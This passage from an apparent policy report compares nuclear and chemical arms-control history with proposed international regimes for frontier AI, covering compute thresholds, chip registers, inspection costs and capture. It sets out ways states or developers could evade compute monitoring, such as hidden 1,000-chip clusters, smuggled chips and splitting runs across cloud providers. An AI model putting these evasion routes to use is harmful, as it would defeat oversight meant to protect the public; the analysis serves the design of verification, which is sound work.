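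The signal is clear because plants outside the authority's ownership are banned, and a treaty could impose that ban without creating an international owner. But countries wanted nuclear power and medicine, and they were unlikely to accept the ban unless somebody supplied both. An international owner could also recruit scientists more easily, because it could offer them research as well as policing. It could build plants that were easy to audit, and leave a uranium deposit in the ground if mining there would be hard to check.

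The authority would still need to do some inspection. Its geologists would survey countries for uranium, and its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give advice and see what was going on. If it suspected a secret plant somewhere it had no right to enter, it might ask an international court to request access.

The consultants admitted that the authority could not defend its plants against their host countries. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles evenly enough that if one country seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would distribute its compute less evenly, with half of it on American soil. If the United States seized that half, the other founders would have to pool everything they had to match it.

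### From the Baruch Plan to rejection

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it before presenting it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists the main changes. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could veto the punishment in the Security Council. The Soviet Union would have to open its uranium resources to a survey before the United States gave up anything comparable. Private industry would do the mining and refining. A history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, counts only the rules on punishment as a major change.

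Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and punish violations under their own laws. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

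Some of the plan's problems were technical and unrelated to the Cold War. Twelve days after the consultants' report came out, the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced that Manhattan Project scientists had met to reconsider how much protection denaturing gave. Zaidi and Dafoe say it is not technically possible to make fuel that nobody can use for weapons. Diluting enriched uranium makes it useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again, but there is no practical way to do the same with plutonium. Without reliable denaturing, the authority would have had to own the power stations too, or inspect them much more closely.

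The leader and its rivals will also disagree about who should go first in any transfer to an international owner. Acheson's committee estimated that the first round of American disclosures might save a capable country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal the only two things it had to bargain with, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits, before the United States decided whether to proceed.

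Zaidi and Dafoe add that monitoring thorough enough to rule out a secret weapons programme may expose a country's defences. This problem applies equally to inspection and ownership. The Soviet Union regarded extensive foreign access to its territory as a fundamental risk, but the United States would have needed that access to be confident in the agreement.

Even a better plan would probably have failed in 1946. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, says Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build the bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected to keep the lead for years and thought the bomb gave them diplomatic power. Disputes over Poland and Iran and the discovery of Soviet spies had eroded trust. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough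 causes to explain the failure.

The same files show that inspection alone had little chance either. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his government looked as if it opposed verification altogether. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but the Wilson Center cautions that he may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. The rejection of the Baruch Plan is therefore poor evidence that countries prefer inspection to ownership, and better evidence that the country in the lead will find it hard to design an acceptable plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study concluding that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would not consider an AI plan fair if it did the same. China could raise this objection to a project in which the United States held 52%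 of the equity.

### Declarations and material accounting

The IAEA, which began work in 1957, was much weaker than the Atomic Development Authority. President Eisenhower had imagined it as a bank to which countries would give some of their uranium, but few gave much. Its statute let it apply safeguards to material it supplied, and to a country's other activities if that country asked. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

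A country under these comprehensive safeguards declares its nuclear material and plants, and the operators keep accounts. Inspectors check the records, take their own measurements and calculate how much material is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The balance is rarely zero, because measurements are imperfect. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb. Suppose a large plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, and the standard error of its annual balance is 1% of that amount, or 80 kg. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it were at least about 3.3 standard errors, which is about 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

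Inspectors can check the material balance more often and add seals and cameras, but the arithmetic supports the consultants' fears about the biggest plants. Accounting works much better at an ordinary power station, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies.

### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

This accounting covered only what a country had declared. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere, and they uncovered a large weapons programme. That June they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

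Iraq had chosen a method that the United States used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as inefficient, and Western intelligence had largely overlooked it. The consultants had worried that inspectors would not recognise a new technology, but this obsolete one also escaped detection. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to build a bomb from its declared reactor fuel between two inspections.

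In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that countries can choose to accept. Countries that accept it must report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mining, some research and the manufacture of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take dust samples. The IAEA has said that such visits in 2019 and 2020 found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran. The agency was still asking Iran to explain them years later.

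The agency's findings depend heavily on the Additional Protocol. The IAEA reached these conclusions about 2024 for countries with comprehensive safeguards:

| Conclusion | Countries |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material was in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material was in peaceful use, but checks for undeclared material were continuing | 61 |
| Declared material was in peaceful use, with no Additional Protocol in force | 31 |

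The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept IAEA inspection only voluntarily. NEI Magazine notes that the IAEA cannot enter all of their nuclear facilities and draws conclusions only about selected ones. An AI agency with the same powers would inspect the countries that were behind in AI but leave out much of the American and Chinese industry. The IAEA's experience shows that most countries will accept intrusive checks, but the leading powers exempted themselves from the most important ones.

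In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 sites. NEI Magazine reports just over 14,000 days of fieldwork for 2023. If 300 inspectors worked 220 days a year at one enrichment plant, as the 1946 estimate suggests, they would spend 66,000 days there, nearly five times the IAEA's worldwide total for 2023. Cameras and remote sensors explain part of the difference. The agency also accepts a lower level of certainty than the consultants wanted.

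The IAEA employs about 2,500 people, a few hundred of them as inspectors. Members still owed it €124.2 million, according to the EU, nearly a third of what it charged them for 2025. That implies a regular budget of roughly €400 million. The United States and China account for 45% of that budget, and both increasingly pay late, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, warned that it might soon be unable to meet its legal obligations.

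### When a country stops cooperating

North Korea's case shows that inspection can detect a violation without stopping it. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused further access, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

In Iran, inspectors have lost track of nuclear material that they used to measure. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let the IAEA back into them since (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency stopped all its fieldwork in the country in February 2026. Some has resumed, but the only inspections in the quarter before November were at the undamaged Bushehr power station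 (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). Inspectors have never entered an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate put Iran's most sensitive uranium stockpile at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. The stockpile was 60% uranium-235, so it contained about 265 kg of that isotope, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check this stockpile for 17 months.

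Iran blames the attacks for the disruption. Its ambassador said that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran has also objected to an American reward for information about its nuclear programme. Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Whoever is right, a country that expects an attack has a reason to keep inspectors away from sites that might be bombed next.

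Ownership would not have solved this problem either. An internationally owned plant at Isfahan would have had international staff, and bombing it would have done the attackers more political harm. But the staff could not have stopped Iran from expelling them and keeping the uranium.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there could be as many as 25 by the 1970s. Inspection helped keep the number down, because a country that gives up weapons wants to know that its neighbours have done so too. American security guarantees and pressure on allies probably mattered at least as much, and nobody can separate the effects neatly.

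### Partial ownership of nuclear fuel

A 1957 treaty set up Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which legally owns most of the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian plants. But the treaty gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, so power companies have most of the residual control rights. Material for defence, including that in France's nuclear weapons, is exempt from Euratom's ownership. A European agency formally has the exclusive right to sign supply contracts, but power companies usually negotiate their own and send them to it for signature. Euratom's influence comes mainly from its inspectors, who could do their work even if Euratom did not own the material. States that took legal title to AI chips on similar terms would gain very little control over what companies did with them.

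Urenco is jointly owned in a fuller sense. The British, Dutch and West German governments agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. Today the British and Dutch governments own a third each, and two German power companies own the rest. A committee of the three governments must approve sensitive decisions, such as sharing the technology with another country. Urenco now has roughly 30% of the world enrichment market, so joint ownership by governments doesn't always produce a slow or unprofitable organisation. Unlike ITER, Urenco sells a standard product to customers who can buy elsewhere.

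Urenco also lost centrifuge designs to theft. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch company that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Two years later his employers had him help translate secret German centrifuge designs. At the end of 1975 he took designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to build an enrichment plant. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

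Sharing work among three countries gave more people access to the secrets, and German designs needed a Dutch translation only because the project was international. But spies such as Klaus Fuchs also passed on secrets from the Manhattan Project, which a single government ran. The three-country case supports MacAskill's and Belfield's concern that secrets would be harder to keep in a multinational project, but it doesn't show how much harder.

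Urenco has since become more careful. It supplies centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as "black boxes" that the host country may use but not examine.

The theft also undermined the 1946 plan's assumption that enrichment plants would probably always be huge and use enormous amounts of power. The consultants had conceded that this was "not a law of nature". Centrifuge plants are much smaller and use a small fraction of the electricity, so they are easier to hide. An international monopoly might have delayed the spread of centrifuges, but once the designs had leaked, it would have needed inspectors to search for small secret plants.

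Iran's experience with Eurodif shows that a minority owner can be denied a plant's output. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Sweden set up the company in 1973 to enrich uranium in southern France. Sweden soon left, and Iran acquired an indirect stake of about 10% and lent $1 billion towards the plant. After the 1979 revolution, Iran cancelled its nuclear contracts and stopped paying. It later asked for its share of the uranium, but France refused. The two countries settled in 1991, when France agreed to repay the loan with interest, about $1.6 billion in all. Iran kept its shares but received no enriched uranium.

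This is hold-up by a host state, though Iran had broken its commitments first. France controlled the site and the technology, and Iran got money instead of the fuel it had invested to obtain. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A government that bought shares in an American AI company to secure access to its models would run a similar risk, and might respond by building its own models.

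The IAEA's fuel bank is a modest attempt to reassure such countries. Since 2019 the agency has owned about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill one large reactor. A country that keeps its safeguards agreement can buy from the bank if its normal supply is cut off for political reasons. Governments and a private foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gave $150 million to set it up. Many developing countries objected to giving up their right to enrich uranium, so the bank does not require this. No country is known to have used the bank, which may mean that it reassures them or only that the commercial market supplies enough fuel. Cheap access to a jointly owned AI model could weaken a country's case for building its own, but it would not prohibit training runs outside the joint project.

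### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and no international body owns any of the chemicals it covers. Private companies around the world use many of these chemicals to make plastics, medicines and pesticides. In that respect the chemical industry resembles AI more than the nuclear industry of 1946 did. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with about 500 staff, inspects weapons stockpiles and a selection of industrial plants. Its inspectors follow rules that protect trade secrets. The convention applies to the United States, Russia and China on the same terms as every other member.

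By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Owners of large stockpiles wanted to get rid of ageing weapons that were dangerous to store, which made the job easier. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop it. No member has ever requested one, perhaps because a government that accused another and found nothing would look foolish or invite an inspection of its own sites.

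Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up within a year. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration, and investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites linked to the programme, far more than he had declared. Inspection removed a large arsenal during a civil war, but Assad's government still had enough chemical weapons to continue its attacks.

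Russia destroyed the last of its declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017. Five months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. The British government blamed Russia, which denied it. The OPCW confirmed which poison it was but had no way to find a laboratory that could make a few grams of it. Using any poison as a weapon was already illegal, but Novichoks were not on the convention's lists of chemicals that members must declare. The convention was an incomplete contract, and members closed this gap in 2019 by adding Novichoks to the lists. They did not need to own any laboratories to do this, but they acted only after someone had exploited the gap.

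### Which lessons depend on uranium

The 1946 consultants knew that their plan depended on the physical fact that atomic energy required uranium. They wrote that control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Nuclear safeguards rely on several properties of uranium and plutonium that AI shares only partly or not at all.

| Property of nuclear material | Closest equivalent in AI |
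|---|---|
| Every bomb programme needs uranium, which has few other large uses | Frontier training needs advanced chips, but most chips do ordinary commercial work |
| Stolen material leaves a gap in the accounts | A chip that disappears leaves a gap, but a copied model does not |
| Handling uranium leaves particles that last for years | A finished training run may leave few traces outside the developer's own records |
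| The amount needed for a bomb changes slowly | The compute needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve |

Accounting should work better for chips than for plutonium, because inspectors can count chips exactly. But a count would not show what the chips were computing. The plan's "red light" applies only partly to AI, because data centres are ordinary commercial buildings and finding one would not by itself be a warning. An exclusive AI project could recreate the signal by banning all large outside data centres, but the ban would also cover a lot of harmless business.

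The shrinking threshold may be the biggest difference. The consultants wanted a system that would hold for a decade or two, and the IAEA has used much the same significant quantities since the 1970s. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 10²⁵ after two years and 10²⁴ after four to cover equally capable models. Many more companies and universities would fall under the rules, so an international owner or inspectorate would have to keep expanding.

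Seizure by a host, late payment by the largest members and disputes over who discloses first could arise with any material. Zaidi and Dafoe also point to a difference that could make AI agreements harder. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, more weapons add little to its security. Nobody has yet identified a comparable level of AI at which a government could safely stop.

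## What AI inspection would have to detect, and at what cost

An AI inspectorate would mainly have to check what the chips in declared data centres were computing and look for undeclared data centres. Nuclear inspectors do similar work, but a chip can switch from lawful to forbidden work in seconds, much faster than anyone could convert a reactor to weapons production. How much of each task the inspectorate would have to do depends on the regime.

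| Regime | Checks at declared sites | Search for undeclared sites | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and inspection | Whether every large run has a licence and keeps to its conditions | Needed | Whether developers test their models carefully |
| Exclusive project owning most AI compute | Few, since the project decides what its own chips do | Needed | Whether the project's staff follow its rules |
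| Exclusive project in one facility | Whether commercial data centres elsewhere are training forbidden models | Needed | Whether the project's staff follow its rules |
| Halt to frontier training | Whether any chips are training above a low limit | Needed, down to small clusters | Whether researchers are working on forbidden topics |

An exclusive project therefore avoids most checks on declared sites only if it owns most of the chips.

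### A draft treaty for a halt

The most detailed plan for both tasks is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft treaty aims for a halt that could last for decades, so its limits are much lower than they would be under an authority that licensed further development. Scher and colleagues call these limits their best guesses.

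| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, when training an existing model further | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and would have been illegal.

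Any cluster of connected or neighbouring chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and move the small ones into monitored sites. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

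The draft does not require governments to buy any chips. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, and the owners of small clusters could use their chips remotely after the chips were moved. But an international technical body could change the limits and the list of approved techniques, subject to a veto by the United States or China. In Hart's terms, the body would take over some of the residual control rights without owning the hardware.

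At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare what their chips had been doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to see whether they got the same result. If 5% of the declared jobs were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. Rerunning work shows only whether the declarations are true, so inspectors would need the power and network measurements to find out whether the chips had also done undeclared work.

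A halt makes one part of inspection easier because inspectors could allow only slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. A licensing authority couldn't impose this limit at a site where training was legal, so its inspectors would have to distinguish a licensed run from an unlicensed one on the same machines.

The use of finished models is harder to police. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 weren't good enough at AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if capabilities kept growing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now describes AI systems as increasingly automating the work of building their successors. A treaty signed today would probably have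 to cover the use of models for AI research too. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes hard caps on the compute used for both training and running models, which would give inspectors many more data centres to watch closely.

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their plan. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information, industry and financial markets would bear costs, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower could still use their chip register in a licensing regime.

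### How quickly a hidden cluster could break the rules

The draft includes estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach its limit. These assume that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. The table adds the time needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations at the same speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Target for registering such clusters | Difficulty of finding one |
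|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

The hardest cases for the draft are clusters of around 1,000 chips. The chips in such a cluster would draw about 0.7 megawatts, a tiny fraction of what the biggest sites use, and could finish a forbidden run in under two weeks. Clusters that small hardly matter for a limit of 10²⁶ operations, which is an advantage of a high licensing threshold as long as models below it are safe.

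Under the draft, a country would have to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. Each country would face at most 20 of these challenge inspections a year. But the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each one unanimously, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would keep using their own intelligence services, which could report a suspicious building but could not get inspectors inside.

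### When the threat of detection is enough

Inspectors don't need to catch every cheat if the penalty is large enough. Suppose that cheating brings a gain of *G*, that the cheat keeps the gain even if caught, and that the inspectors catch the cheat with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F*. Cheating does not pay if

p × F > G

Suppose there are three checks, such as satellite images, sales records and tips from employees, and each catches 40% of cheats. If the checks are independent, a cheat has a 0.6³, or about 22%, chance of escaping all three, so together they catch about 78%. To deter a cheat who would gain $10 billion, the penalty would then have to be at least $10 billion / 0.784, or about $12.8 billion.

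Real checks are seldom independent. If inspectors choose which buildings to visit from satellite images, a site that looks ordinary from above will probably escape both the satellite check and the visit. Similarly, a chip that never appeared in the sales records won't show up as missing from the register. In the table, "partly dependent" means that half the time the three checks all succeed or all fail together. The last column assumes that inspectors stop the cheating before it yields any gain, so the penalty has to exceed G(1 − p)/p.

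| Relationship between the checks | Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Penalty needed if detection prevents the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78% | $12.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Partly dependent | 59% | $16.9 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Completely dependent | 40% | $25 billion | $15 billion |

Catching an illicit training run before it finishes is therefore important, especially if the cheat is a government that expects a decisive military advantage, because no fine would outweigh that advantage.

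The penalty also has to be believable. If a cheat sees only an even chance of being penalised, the penalty needed to deter it rises from $12.8 billion to $25.5 billion. Anthropic or OpenAI could pay that, but a start-up couldn't. The draft allows trade sanctions against countries, then sabotage of their computer systems and, as a last resort, military strikes on their data centres. But a nuclear-armed state might doubt that anyone would bomb it over a training run.

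### Falling compute requirements

All these limits depend on the number of operations being a reasonable guide to danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the cluster size that inspectors have to watch falls at the same rate. A capability that requires sixteen H100s today would require about five next year. In three years it would require less than one, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

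The draft deals with this by banning research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to monitor. But a few people with a good idea and ordinary computers would be hard to find. A licensing regime that allowed progress could not ban this research.

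Some thresholds already appear out of date, based on recent figures from Anthropic. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan's statement in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Belfield's licensing plan would start with notification of runs above about 10²⁶ operations, so it would have missed most of these models. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would require approval only above 10²⁷.

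In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation than most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. At MIRI's assumed speed, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about four months. To enforce Anthropic's proposed threshold, inspectors would therefore have to find clusters of that size, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone can.

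In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic was describing only most of its models, so its largest might still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower and would probably still have covered these models. The figures therefore undermine licensing at high thresholds more than a halt at a low one, although the low limit would also become less effective if research continued.

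### Perplexity as an alternative yardstick

A regime could limit what a model can do instead of the compute that went into it. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) would do this with pretraining loss, which developers often express as perplexity. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next, then over *N* fragments

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

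The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. If those figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had two equally likely options.

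Perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations does not capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who thinks this makes perplexity a much better measure than compute, though perhaps still not exactly the right one.

*Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report by oaoage, summarises two objections Kaplan raised in addition to the point that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The first is that developers can shift the loss by changing how they set up the training or format the test. The second is that a cap could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Scores from Anthropic's internal capability index show how much of a model's capability the loss can fail to capture.

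| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.88 would have allowed o3 and banned GPT-4.5, the less capable model by this index. The index is Anthropic's own, but GPT-4o and o1 are so far apart on it that a modest error wouldn't change the conclusion.

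Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's essays on the proposal name no outside verifier. Inspectors could make the losses comparable by testing every company's models on the same secret text, though this would not help them find a hidden data centre. They would need access to each model before reinforcement learning, and they would have to keep the text out of the training data.

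Kaplan prefers using several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check how compute is divided between uses and how well staff oversee the company's AI agents. These measures are more closely related to the dangers than perplexity or compute. They also require much deeper access and more judgement, so a company would have more grounds to dispute an inspector's findings.

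### Smuggled and rented chips

Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate was 660,000. Just 1% of those 660,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in two days, or one of 10²⁶ in under six months. A secret project would still need algorithms as good as Anthropic's to get a model comparable to Anthropic's from the longer run.

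The smugglers hid these chips from the American government, not necessarily from the Chinese one. If China joined an agreement in good faith, its police and tax officials could find many of them, and they could make up most of the chips it declared. If it wanted to cheat, these would be obvious chips to hide first, because American suppliers had never recorded them as going to China, and they could make up most of what it hid.

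Rented chips pose a different difficulty because the customer may be in another country. The draft would let non-members continue renting chips in member countries, where inspectors could see how the chips were used. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that this oversight would stop outsiders from using members' data centres for forbidden training. Members could also ban such rentals.

A customer might also divide the work among several cloud companies. Under a licensing regime with a single threshold of 10²⁶ operations, two companies could each handle half of a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ without either seeing a job that needed a licence. The draft makes this harder to hide because developers have to report runs at a hundredth of the banned size, so a customer would have to split a banned run into more than 100 pieces to keep each one below the reporting threshold. Slow connections between distant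 sites make splitting a run difficult, and the draft would ban research into making it easier. A licensing authority could make splitting easier to detect by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and report large jobs to one office.

### Inspectors, money and secrets

MIRI's draft has no budget, but a rough estimate is possible. Epoch AI's map of 96 large data centres covers 44% of the world's AI compute. If the rest is in sites of similar size, there are about 220 in all. The estimate below also rests on these assumptions:

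- Two inspectors are on duty at each site day and night, which takes ten people per site. The US nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, though not around the clock.
- Ten developers each have a team of 20 inspectors in their offices.
- Thirty countries each receive 20 challenge inspections a year, the most that the draft allows, and each takes six people ten days.
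- An inspector works 220 days a year, every inspector needs one support worker, and each employee costs $250,000 a year.

| Arrangement | Inspectors at data centres | Inspectors at developers | Inspectors searching for hidden sites | Annual cost with support staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing with resident inspectors | 2,200 | 200 | 160 | $1.3 billion |
| Licensing with four visits a year by four people for five days | 80 | 200 | 160 | $220 million |
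| Exclusive project owning 20 of the sites | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | $1.2 billion |
| Exclusive project owning all 220 sites | 0 | 200 | 160 | $180 million |

In the last two rows, the 200 inspectors at developers work inside the project's own laboratory. The true number of sites is probably higher, because much of the compute missing from the map may be in smaller data centres. Equipment, satellite images and the chips for rerunning work would cost extra.

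Resident inspectors would cost around three times the IAEA's regular budget but less than 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, so money is not the main obstacle to inspection. Recruitment may be, since the estimate calls for about 2,560 inspectors and the leading developers have only about 5,000 technical staff. Most of the inspectors watching data centres wouldn't need to be AI researchers, but the 200 stationed at the developers would, and the estimated $250,000 per inspector would not attract many researchers. Budgeting $1 million for each of those 200 would add $150 million a year.

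Owning all the sites would save about $1.1 billion a year compared with using resident inspectors, but buying the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would cost about $500 billion at MIRI's price of roughly $31,000 per H100. The saving is therefore a poor reason to buy the chips. A better reason would be that an owner can know what its chips are doing when inspectors can't. Occasional visits are cheap but would miss a lot, because a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in an afternoon.

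Inspectors would also learn many secrets. If the ten developers each carried out six reportable runs a year, then under rules like the draft's the inspectorate could see the code, data, compute estimate and saved versions of the model for each of the 60 runs, which makes 240 sets of secrets. Updating the register four times a year for each of the 220 sites would add 880 more, with details such as the site's location, the number of chips and the connections between them.

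If each of the 2,560 inspectors had a 0.1% chance of leaking secrets in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 92% (1 − 0.999²⁵⁶⁰). With the 440 inspectors needed for occasional visits, it would be about 36%. An exclusive project would let fewer outsiders in, but its own staff would know the same secrets and come from many countries.

The draft offers some protection by barring inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site and requiring the technical body to log who had looked at what. However, the body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so each would hold information about the other's developers. That might be tolerable during a halt, when nobody could lawfully use the information for a large training run, but it would be much harder to accept while the companies were still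 competing.

Banning storage devices protects a model's weights better than ideas, because an inspector can remember a training method and describe it to others. If a leaked method cut the compute needed for training by two-thirds, it would weaken a compute threshold as much as a year of ordinary progress.

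## Capture of inspectors and of international owners

Economists say an overseer is captured when it comes to serve those it oversees, or one powerful member, instead of its mandate. Captured inspectors may no longer want to find anything wrong, which would make them useless even if they kept every secret they learned. A jointly owned project can also be captured, because its managers, contractors and host governments have their own interests.

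### How an industry wins over its regulator

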